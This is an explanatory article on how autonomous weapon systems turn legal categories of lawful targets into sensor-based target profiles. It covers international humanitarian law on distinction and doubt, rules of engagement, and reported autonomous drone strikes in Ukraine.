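# Permission to use force based on perceived status in autonomous targeting systems

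## How permission to use force comes to depend on what a machine perceives

Permission to use force in war usually covers a category of person or thing, not a named individual. For example, soldiers may fire on enemy combatants, tanks, or someone about to shoot at them. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It can carry out such a permission only if its makers and users have translated the category into something sensors can measure, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a speed. Whether it strikes then depends on what it perceives, which may be wrong.

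### From the category to the strike

Under the rule of distinction, international humanitarian law (the law that governs the conduct of war) allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Holding a rifle does not by itself make someone a combatant. A commander who gives the order "engage armed men in this area" has concluded, from what the unit knows about the area, that the men who carry rifles there are enemy fighters. In that order, "armed man" is an observable sign that stands in for the legal category "enemy fighter".

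A camera records light or heat, so software must infer even the sign itself, such as a rifle, which may be a dark line a few pixels long when seen from a drone. The software compares the pattern with what it learned from training images and computes a score for "person with weapon", say 0.91. If the people who set up the weapon chose a threshold of 0.85, the weapon fires. *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, describes the same sequence, in which sensors gather data, algorithms sort it by profiles that people encoded beforehand, and a mechanism applies force without a human looking at the data in between. The contours, features and gestures that the software detects are only "proxy indicators" for human beings.

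Each step can fail, and the remedies differ. If a system killed a farmer because its classifier mistook his long-handled hoe for a gun, better optics might have prevented the error. But a system that targets armed people would kill a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves even if its camera and classifier were perfect, because carrying a rifle is a poor sign that someone is a lawful target. The same system would miss a fighter who has left his rifle in the car, although he is a lawful target. Article 36 argues more generally that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

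It helps to write the conditions side by side. Let C mean that a man is an enemy combatant, A that he is armed, s the score that the software gives him and t the threshold. Then, roughly:

- the law permits the attack if C;
- the order permits it if A;
- the weapon fires if s ≥ t.

The commander is relying on A to indicate C in this area, and the engineers are relying on s ≥ t to indicate A. Permission depends on the real properties, C and A, but the weapon can use only the score s, and even a very high score doesn't make the shepherd a combatant.

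Human soldiers also act on perceptions and make mistakes. But a soldier judges a particular man while looking at him, and may notice that he is herding sheep. With an autonomous weapon, people make the judgement earlier, before anyone knows who will come into view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, stresses this difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that it has since revised. The paper says that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. It also says that the weapon's performance depends on whether the profile fits the legal definition of a target, whether the sensors detect what the profile requires, whether the software or fuse responds correctly, and whether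 the munition hits what the system selected.

### What the terms cover

A target profile is the set of sensor readings that an autonomous weapon treats as a target. It might be the outline of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. For the order about armed men, the profile would be any pattern of pixels that scores above the threshold.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to strike. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins then or only when something matches the profile. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful and they have no later chance to do so. On this view, a commander who activates the weapon at dawn must have considered every strike it could make, anywhere in the area, until someone switches it off, including one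 on a shepherd who arrives at noon.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above is close to the US Defense Department's, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and some weapons that meet it are decades old, including landmines and missiles that home in on radars.

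Other definitions draw the line elsewhere, sometimes where it is politically convenient. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the definition. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this is too broad, because a purely defensive system can also kill people on the ground with debris from a missile it shoots down. Their objection matters for any rule about weapons that target people, because a weapon can kill people without targeting them.

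A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. For example, a program might search hours of drone footage and mark possible gun positions for an analyst. Like an autonomous weapon, it uses observable signs to stand in for a target's category, but a person judges its output before any strike. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

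### Status, conduct and the place of the human

Permission to attack a person can depend on their status or their conduct. Status-based permission allows an attack on someone for what they are, so an enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is a lawful target, armed or not. Conduct-based permission allows an attack on someone for what they are doing or about to do. A civilian planting a roadside bomb, for example, loses protection only while taking part in the fighting. The exact tests are intricate, but the distinction affects what a machine must detect. Status can be invisible to a sensor, as when a fighter wears no uniform. Conduct is easier to observe, but its meaning often depends on intent, and it may last only seconds.

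The rule "engage armed men" is hard to classify as based on either conduct or status. It looks conduct-based because carrying a weapon is something a person does, but the commander is using that conduct as evidence of the men's status.

A second pair of terms describes the operator's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not strike until a person acts. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a single-action pistol. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can step in. One example is a ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode, with a sailor at the console who can stop it.

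Usage varies. The entry's example of a human on the loop is a self-aiming rifle that picks the moment to fire at a target a person has selected. Because a person selects the target, the rifle would not count as an autonomous weapon under the American or the ICRC definition. The entry classifies the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun of the kind just described, as having a human out of the loop, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. Both descriptions of the gun are defensible, since the sailor has a stop button but perhaps only a few seconds to use it.

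### Weapons already in use

The Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that uses radar to find incoming missiles and shoot them down just before impact. Active protection systems destroy rockets and missiles approaching tanks and other armoured vehicles. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until their sensors detect emissions from a military radar, then dive at it.

Civilians seldom match the target profiles of these weapons. Very little besides a missile, for example, flies at a warship at a missile's speed. The ICRC calls such targets military objectives by nature, meaning that they are inherently military. It says a weapon that reacts to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, whereas one set to find the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Almost anything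 with the submarine's signature is an enemy submarine, so writing the profile largely settles the distinction between military and civilian objects.

The ICRC considers landmines to be unsophisticated autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine explodes at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so in a narrow sense machines have long selected people as targets. The mine's target profile includes no condition about the person's status, and a child can trigger it just as a soldier can.

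### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has brought autonomy to cheap attack weapons. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes both armies using drones along the front that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. Radio jamming is a large part of the reason, since it is hard to stop such a drone by cutting its link to the pilot. Charter 97's *NYT: AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), which covers the same reporting, mentions this resistance to jamming.

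Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone…* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, machine vision had been used on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. That distinction is becoming less clear, though. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found, hit"), quote someone who praises software that spots a target from a kilometre away, even when the pilot may not see it at all, and guides the drone to it with a small square on the screen. If pilots accept a square around something they cannot make out, it is hard to say that they chose the target.

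On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone crossed that boundary. It exploded near a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, all civilians. Operators had sent it towards the station, but it selected a target by itself on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

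The evidence that the drone was autonomous is that it had a camera but no antenna for a link to an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals. Ukrainian specialists also found an Nvidia computer worth a few hundred dollars, containing terrain images and unencrypted code that showed what kinds of object the system was meant to attack. All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were its own, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the published article.

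So the best-documented case concerns a weapon that was looking for an object. The people died because it missed.

### Whether any system picks out people

The most specific public claim about a newer weapon that selects people without an operator comes from a manufacturer. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a single test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

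There are good reasons to treat this as a claim rather than an established fact. Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, and the remark came at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування…* (2026) reports that human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead soldiers. The cause of death was inferred, and soldiers near Bakhmut could have died in other ways. The same article cites a Ukrainian commander who says his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

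If the account is fully accurate, it shows that a drone can find and kill people without a pilot. But the drone's instruction contained no condition such as "armed" or "enemy", so the account is not evidence that software can apply one. Any safeguard lay entirely in the choice of where to use the drone.

Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza. No deaths from attacks in these tests were publicly known as of late August 2026.

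### How present use is changing

The ICRC's survey of military practice is more reassuring than these cases. Armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature. They use most of these weapons where no civilians are present, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. In almost all cases an operator supervises in real time and can intervene, though mines are again the exception. The ICRC wants a treaty that would make much of this practice legally binding.

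Article 36 points out a drawback of keeping civilians away. Once an army has declared an area empty, anyone found inside may be expected to prove that they are not a target, even though the law puts the burden of proof on the attacker.

The ICRC lists several trends: the rapid spread of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and a wider range of targets and settings, including the use of autonomy in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Fedorov argues that machines should do the fighting wherever possible, according to the headline of NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

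The Zaporizhzhia drone differed from the older practice on every count. It was mobile and flew into a city. A propane tank at a filling station is ordinarily a civilian object, and its shape does not show whether an army is using the fuel. The drone had no antenna, so no operator could have called it off when the building came between it and the tanks.

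## Who may lawfully be attacked, and what the law requires in doubt

The rules on which people and objects may lawfully be attacked are mostly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. No article of the protocol mentions autonomous weapons, so anyone who activates one has to meet the same tests as a gunner or a pilot.

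### The tests in the treaty

| Article | Rule | What the attacker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives. | Which category a person or thing belongs to |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, consider a person to be a civilian. | How good the evidence is |
| 51 | Do not make civilians the object of attack, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Do not attack indiscriminately. | What a civilian is doing now, and for which side |
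| 52 | Attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. | How the enemy uses the object or will use it, and what destroying it would gain at that moment |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and call off the attack if it turns out not to be one. | What further checks are practicable |

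The test for objects has two parts, and both must be met at the time of the attack. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of targeting, restates it for infrastructure such as power plants and bridges in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank does so by nature. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill for location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross for purpose, and a hotel where troops are temporarily staying for use. If an army starts drawing fuel from a filling station, the station's fuel tanks may become military objectives by use. They become civilian objects again when the army moves on.

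Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that will kill civilians can still be lawful. A commander may not aim at the cleaners in a headquarters, but may bomb the building knowing that they will probably die, provided that the expected harm is not excessive and the commander has taken feasible steps to reduce it.

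In a war between states, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel. With minor exceptions, everyone else is a civilian.

### Civilians who join in, and members of armed groups

The treaties do not define direct participation in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which sets three criteria. An act has to meet all of them:

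- *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- *Direct causation.* The act brings about that harm in a single causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- *Belligerent nexus.* The act is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict and to harm another.

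A man standing on a roof with a mobile phone meets all three criteria if he is giving a mortar crew the position of an enemy patrol, but none if he is telling his sister which streets are safe. A worker in an ammunition factory helps one side, but the work is too many steps removed from any harm to count as causing it directly. A shopkeeper who shoots at looters in self-defence may directly injure someone, but he isn't doing it to help one side in the war. He keeps his protection even though a camera would show a man in ordinary clothes firing a gun.

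On the ICRC's reading, civilians who take part directly in hostilities lose their protection from attack while preparing for the act, travelling to it, carrying it out and returning from it. A farmer who lays a roadside bomb at night may therefore lawfully be attacked on the way home, but not after arriving there.

This would give a great advantage to full-time insurgents, who could regain protection between attacks. The guidance therefore treats members of organised armed groups as fighters by status if they have a *continuous combat function*, meaning that their lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. They are lawful targets for as long as they keep that role, even when asleep. The group's recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight. Some military lawyers object that this is lopsided, because an enemy may attack a state army's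 cook at any time but not an armed group's cook.

A continuous combat function is among the hardest of these properties to detect with a sensor, because it depends on someone's role over months and the person may show no sign of it on the day of the strike. In practice, attackers infer it from intelligence about past conduct.

### How much doubt bars an attack

Read literally, Article 50(1) requires treating someone as a civilian if there is any doubt about their status, but states do not apply it that way. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, collect several national readings in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), published on the academy's blog Articles of War. Britain applies the rule only where doubt is "substantial". Norway's manual calls for weighing the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying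 it out.

Courts and experts have mostly settled on a standard of reasonableness for cases of doubt. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, a trial chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC says attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

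For years the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015 and amended in 2016, stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" under customary law. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The manual still barred attacks based on hypothetical or speculative grounds.

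The department reversed itself on 31 July 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, described a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under the new text, commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they believe in good faith, based on the information available, that the target is a military objective and take feasible precautions to verify it. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

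In practice, the two versions often lead to the same result. Under both, a commander who knows nothing about a person may not attack, while one with strong evidence may attack despite a lingering doubt. The revision matters most when the evidence is thin or mixed.

Many practitioners disliked the change. Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, argues in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023) that a lawyer cannot usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status without also saying how much information would overcome the presumption. Every military lawyer Cox had asked about the change opposed it. Cox quotes another former army lawyer, Geoff Corn, who thinks commanders are "entitled to some indication of what is sufficient to rebut that presumption". *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University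 site, warned that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) found that the change created confusion about how to implement it.

Nasu and Watts argue that the treaty rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the manual's presumption requires soldiers to begin by treating everyone around them as a civilian. The protocol's drafters had also replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, partly to make it easier for soldiers to understand.

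Schmitt defends the revision in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023). He thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed degree of certainty, because competent attackers don't work with one. In his view, they may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, but less when a mistake would kill more civilians. They should also discount the target's value by the chance that they have misidentified it, that the strike will miss or that destroying it won't have the intended effect. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, agrees in *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) that the law sets no fixed standard of proof, although he shares Nasu and Watts's worry about the word "presume".

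Schmitt seems to be right on the substance. In his example, a person with digging tools beside a road may be about to bury a bomb or may be a farmer. If a convoy that no one can warn will pass in two minutes, it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence than if a drone could watch for another hour. No single figure would suit both situations. But Cox's complaint has more force for a machine than for a commander. A commander can adjust how much evidence to require as the convoy approaches, while an autonomous weapon fires at whatever score its makers or users fixed beforehand. They have to choose that threshold themselves, because the law gives them factors to weigh but does not set a value (a later section deals with the numbers).

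Cox proposes a firmer test, taken from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. An attacker commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if he knows that the target is a civilian. This test is clear, but it covers only when a court may punish an attacker, not everything the law requires of him. Cox accepts that attacking without overcoming the presumption might still be a lesser violation. Even the criminal standard is disputed. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack may also be criminal. Requiring knowledge could let users of autonomous weapons escape liability too easily, since they seldom know who will trigger a strike.

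The 2023 wording appears still to be in force. The ICRC's recent paper on autonomous weapons cites that edition, and no later revision seems to have been announced as of early December 2026. But the legal staff who apply it have changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that were meant to limit harm to civilians. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices. Because the presumption doesn't state a degree of certainty, a lot depends on legal advice, so these changes could affect targeting without any amendment to the text.

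### What the commander could have known

In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to lay waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit never came. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic on that charge because the danger had looked real on the information he had. Under the *Rendulic rule*, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted.

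In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Nathan Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, relies on the rule. The law expects different things of people in different positions because they have different information. A soldier clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy scream and look at him before shooting, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and the law does not require it. Wood extends this to autonomous weapons, arguing that what the user must ensure about wounded enemies depends partly on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

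If less information means a lighter duty, as that reasoning implies, an army might gain by sending a drone with poor sensors. But commanders also have a duty to do what is feasible to verify their targets, and the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon never excuses failing to take a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, on the attack that hit an Iranian primary school in February 2026, applies similar reasoning to human decisions. A commander who strikes from a distance must rely on intelligence from others but remains responsible for assessing its reliability.

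An autonomous weapon also raises the question of when to judge the commander's knowledge. A commander who activates a weapon at dawn does not know that a particular shepherd will arrive at noon, but can foresee that some shepherd will come if people graze sheep there. The ICRC holds that users must account for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. If the operators later see the shepherd approaching and can still switch the weapon off, Article 57 requires them to do so. The Rendulic rule, which protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, gives little protection to one who activated a weapon without asking who normally uses the land.

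### Whether a target profile can contain the tests

The ICRC thinks that legal classifications of this kind cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them for personal gain is committing an ordinary crime and keeps protection from attack, but one who takes them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack for as long as that participation lasts. The thief's movements might be identical in both cases. Objects that are military objectives by purpose raise a similar difficulty, because the attacker has to work out how the enemy intends to use them.

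The ICRC concludes that users should direct autonomous weapons only at targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. In its view, this limits targets to objects that are military by nature and rules out people.

The theft example is persuasive about profiles built from shapes and movements, but less persuasive as proof that only machines face this difficulty, since a drone pilot watching the same theft sees the same pictures. The pilot's advantage is being able to use other information, such as an intercepted call or knowledge of the local black market, and to wait and ask. Engineers could give software some of that information too. The ICRC also argues that the law makes people responsible for these decisions and they remain accountable for them, so a machine cannot take them over however well it classifies.

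Wood agrees that the obligations fall on people, but draws a different conclusion. No one expects a rifle or a bomb to tell soldiers from civilians. Distinction governs how weapons are used, so a commander must know what a particular system does well and badly, and must not send it where its failings would make the attack unlawful. Wood adds that telling targets apart is often a matter of recognising objects, such as a tank or clothing that software can match to an enemy uniform. Where no one wears a uniform, both people and machines should hold their fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting.

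The ICRC agrees with much of this. It says that users must understand how a weapon will behave where they intend to use it, and it regards the use of most existing systems against tanks, radars and missiles as manageable. The main disagreement is about mistakes that the user can foresee.

Wood tests the point with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. It is full of soldiers but usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. He supposes proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and put an adjacent office block at some risk. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. It would kill all the soldiers, and probably three to five civilians as well because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

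Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the commander may even be obliged to choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians. Critics would object that the drone singles out the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood replies that, in the legal sense, only people can attack. The commander's target is the headquarters whichever weapon he uses, and the drone only carries out a process he started.

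If an autonomous weapon used against a headquarters kills a cleaner, whether the death can be lawful depends on what counts as the attack. Wood treats the operation against the headquarters as the attack, so the cleaner's death is incidental harm to be weighed against the military advantage. The ICRC treats each selection and strike of a specific person as a separate attack that began when the weapon was activated. On that view, the cleaner is the object of an attack, and saving more lives overall cannot make that lawful.

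Wood's answer is the more sensible one for the building, because it would be odd if the law protecting civilians required the commander to use the weapon that kills more of them. But the example is unusually favourable to that answer. The headquarters is itself a military objective, and the drone cannot leave it. If the same drone instead flew along a shopping street looking for soldiers, a civilian's death would not be incidental to an attack on any larger objective. The commander could be said to be targeting only the people the software picks out, and he would know that some of them will be civilians. The comparison with a bomb would also fail, because no one could lawfully bomb the whole street to kill a few soldiers.

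### On a front line

Wood's case works best in open country between two uniformed armies, where most vehicles that look like tanks are tanks and few civilians remain. If the target profile is narrow and the area small, the user can judge most possible strikes before activating the system.

Wood notes that certain anti-tank weapons, which search for engine noise or ground vibrations, can mistake construction or farm machinery for armour. He does not think this makes their use unlawful in itself, because destroying enemy tanks may be vital and these may be the most discriminating weapons available. Under the ICRC's stricter view, activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.

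The ICRC's standard, if it covers even a slight chance of error, is hard to reconcile with the rule on doubt. Gunners who attack many targets with a little doubt about each can also expect to hit the wrong one eventually, and the law tolerates this if each decision was reasonable. But gunners check each target as far as they can, while users of an autonomous weapon cannot do so after activating it. A fair reading of Article 57 would probably allow the anti-tank weapon on an empty stretch of steppe but not beside working farms at harvest time.

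Vehicles are also less distinctive than they used to be. Wood reports that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, use civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount rapid assaults. A van heading for the trenches has the same outline whether it is carrying an assault team, which makes it a military objective by use, or going to collect casualties.

At the front, a uniform is good evidence of a person's status, much better than a rifle. It does not settle whether that person is a lawful target, because medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, as do soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

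### In a town

In a town where fighters wear ordinary clothes, a uniform detector would find hardly anyone to attack. A weapon detector would also pick out civilians, who Wood acknowledges may need to carry arms in failed states and civil wars. He therefore wants the attacker to hold fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities. Software could look for an armed person pointing a weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects from attack, and Wood thinks this profile would rarely match a protected person.

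A shopkeeper defending himself against looters is an obvious exception. The looters may be civilians, and he has full protection from attack even while aiming at them, when software might identify him as a lawful target. To exclude him, the system would need to determine who the looters are and why he is shooting. A narrower profile, limited to people firing at the attacking force's own soldiers, would largely avoid that error if the weapon always had those soldiers' locations.

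That profile would also miss a large part of the enemy. Wood lists acts that can amount to direct participation but are hard to detect, including serving as a lookout, directing mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying roadside bombs. He suggests that a conservative program would treat such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise. The doubt rule requires this, and it makes the weapon safer for civilians but far less useful in a town, where it would ignore the man on the roof directing mortar fire by phone. To make the weapon stop him, an army would have to widen the profile, which would then also match the man calling his sister.

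## Rules of engagement: declared hostile forces, hostile intent and carrying a weapon

Commanders translate the law into rules of engagement, orders that tell their forces when they may open fire, so that a soldier who sees a man on a roof with a phone does not have to work through the treaty articles. These orders also reflect policy, so they are often stricter than the law. For instance, a government may forbid its pilots to hit bridges that its own army will need next month.

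The fullest public model is the US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with many passages blacked out. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army lawyers' handbook, still treated the 2005 edition as current. The 2005 rules contain both status-based and conduct-based permissions.

### The conditions and the evidence they need

| Condition | Definition | Evidence |
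|---|---|---|
| Declared hostile force | A force that an authorised US official has declared hostile | Signs that this person or vehicle belongs to the force |
| Hostile act | An attack or other use of force against US forces or others under their protection | The attack itself, and who is making it |
| Hostile intent | "The threat of imminent use of force" against them | Present behaviour, and a judgement about what will follow |
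| Positive identification | Reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military target | Enough evidence that the person belongs to a hostile force or poses a threat |

Once a force is declared hostile, the basis for attacking its members shifts "from conduct to status", as the army's lawyers put it. Troops no longer need to see a threat before attacking, but they may not attack a member who is surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The declaration identifies the hostile group, but soldiers still have to judge whether a particular person belongs to it. Officials may declare even a "civilian" force hostile, but the same rules require troops to obey the law of war, so a declaration does not make a group's civilian fundraisers lawful targets.

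The requirement for positive identification comes from the orders for particular campaigns. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces the laminated card that US soldiers and marines received for the 2003 invasion. The card required "reasonable certainty" about the target but didn't define it numerically, and a soldier who lacked that certainty had to ask the next higher commander. An autonomous weapon would need some equivalent of asking a commander, and one without a radio link could only hold fire.

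### Why hostile intent is a prediction

Soldiers respond to a hostile act after it has begun, but they judge hostile intent before any attack, and if they shoot, the attack they expected may never happen. If they shoot a driver they suspect of having a bomb, a search of the car may later show that he had none. But if they shoot a man who is raising a rifle, no search will show whether he was about to fire it or hand it over.

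The standing rules' chapters on sea and air operations state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The department blacked out nearly all of the examples that follow, but it did release a list of things to consider before firing on an aircraft. The crew may be lost or in distress, hijackers may have control, or the pilot may be trying to defect, any of which could explain an alarming flight path.

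The rules also set no fixed time limit, because "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate or instantaneous". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), based on about 50 interviews with US military personnel, veterans and others, criticises this definition as vague and too broad. There is a reason for some breadth, since a suicide bomber is dangerous well before reaching the checkpoint. But when soldiers have to predict further ahead, more innocent explanations for a person's behaviour remain possible. The standing rules use a narrower definition for operations against drug traffickers, where all available facts must indicate that hostile action "is about to occur".

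Soldiers can sometimes get better evidence by provoking a response. In an *escalation of force*, they shout or signal at an approaching car, dazzle the driver with a light, show their weapons and look again before shooting. The handbook describes such steps as a way of assessing the threat. If the driver stops, the danger has probably passed. One army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers assume a driver who keeps coming has seen the warning and is defying it.

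That assumption is often wrong. The Harvard clinic's interviewees described drivers who had faulty brakes, had the radio on, were not wearing their glasses or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten the people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 205 civilian deaths to such incidents involving international and Afghan government forces from 2008 to 2013. Yearly deaths fell from 38 to 14 in 2012, when the NATO-led force issued new procedures, then rose to 31 in 2013, mostly because of Afghan forces.

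During night raids, soldiers can cause the behaviour that alarms them, because people shout, run or reach for something when strangers break down the door. After a raid in December 2010 killed 15 people, military investigators found that seven were civilians killed because of perceived "hostile intent". The clinic cites a 2013 Pentagon study which found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and often resulted from misjudged intent. Nobody has published a count of the deaths caused by such misjudgements alone.

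### What carrying a weapon shows

The public definitions in the standing rules do not mention carrying a weapon. Soldiers treat a rifle as evidence that someone belongs to a hostile force or is about to shoot, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many civilians also carry rifles. Suppose nine in ten fighters in a district carry rifles openly. If one in a hundred civilian men does too, rifles are ninety times as common among fighters as among civilian men. If three in ten do, rifles are only three times as common among fighters.

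The second district is closer to what the clinic's interviewees described in Afghanistan and Iraq, where fighters wore civilian clothes and civilians carried guns. The armed civilians include shepherds, shopkeepers and men who expect to defend their homes. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, warned in a 2010 directive that Afghan men had learned to respond aggressively when someone threatened their home, and that soldiers sometimes interpreted this as an insurgent act. A man who comes to the door with a gun at two in the morning may be prepared to use it against people he takes for robbers. The soldiers may have a right to defend themselves, but the gun does not show that he is an insurgent.

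The law of war does mention carrying arms openly, but as a condition that irregular fighters may have to meet to qualify as prisoners of war if captured. Military medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protection.

Commanders can allow troops to fire on an armed man only if he is aiming at them, as Wood suggests for software, but this leaves the troops less time to react. They can also ban weapons from a street, which makes carrying a rifle there more suspicious if people know about the ban.

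### From a soldier's card to a machine's instructions

The handbook recommends short sentences and few qualifications for soldiers' cards, and it advises against restating the law of war in the rules. This works because soldiers use training and common sense to fill in what the card leaves out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) that machines cannot do the same. She points out that military rules need interpretation in each situation, whereas designers must specify a machine's conditions unambiguously in advance.

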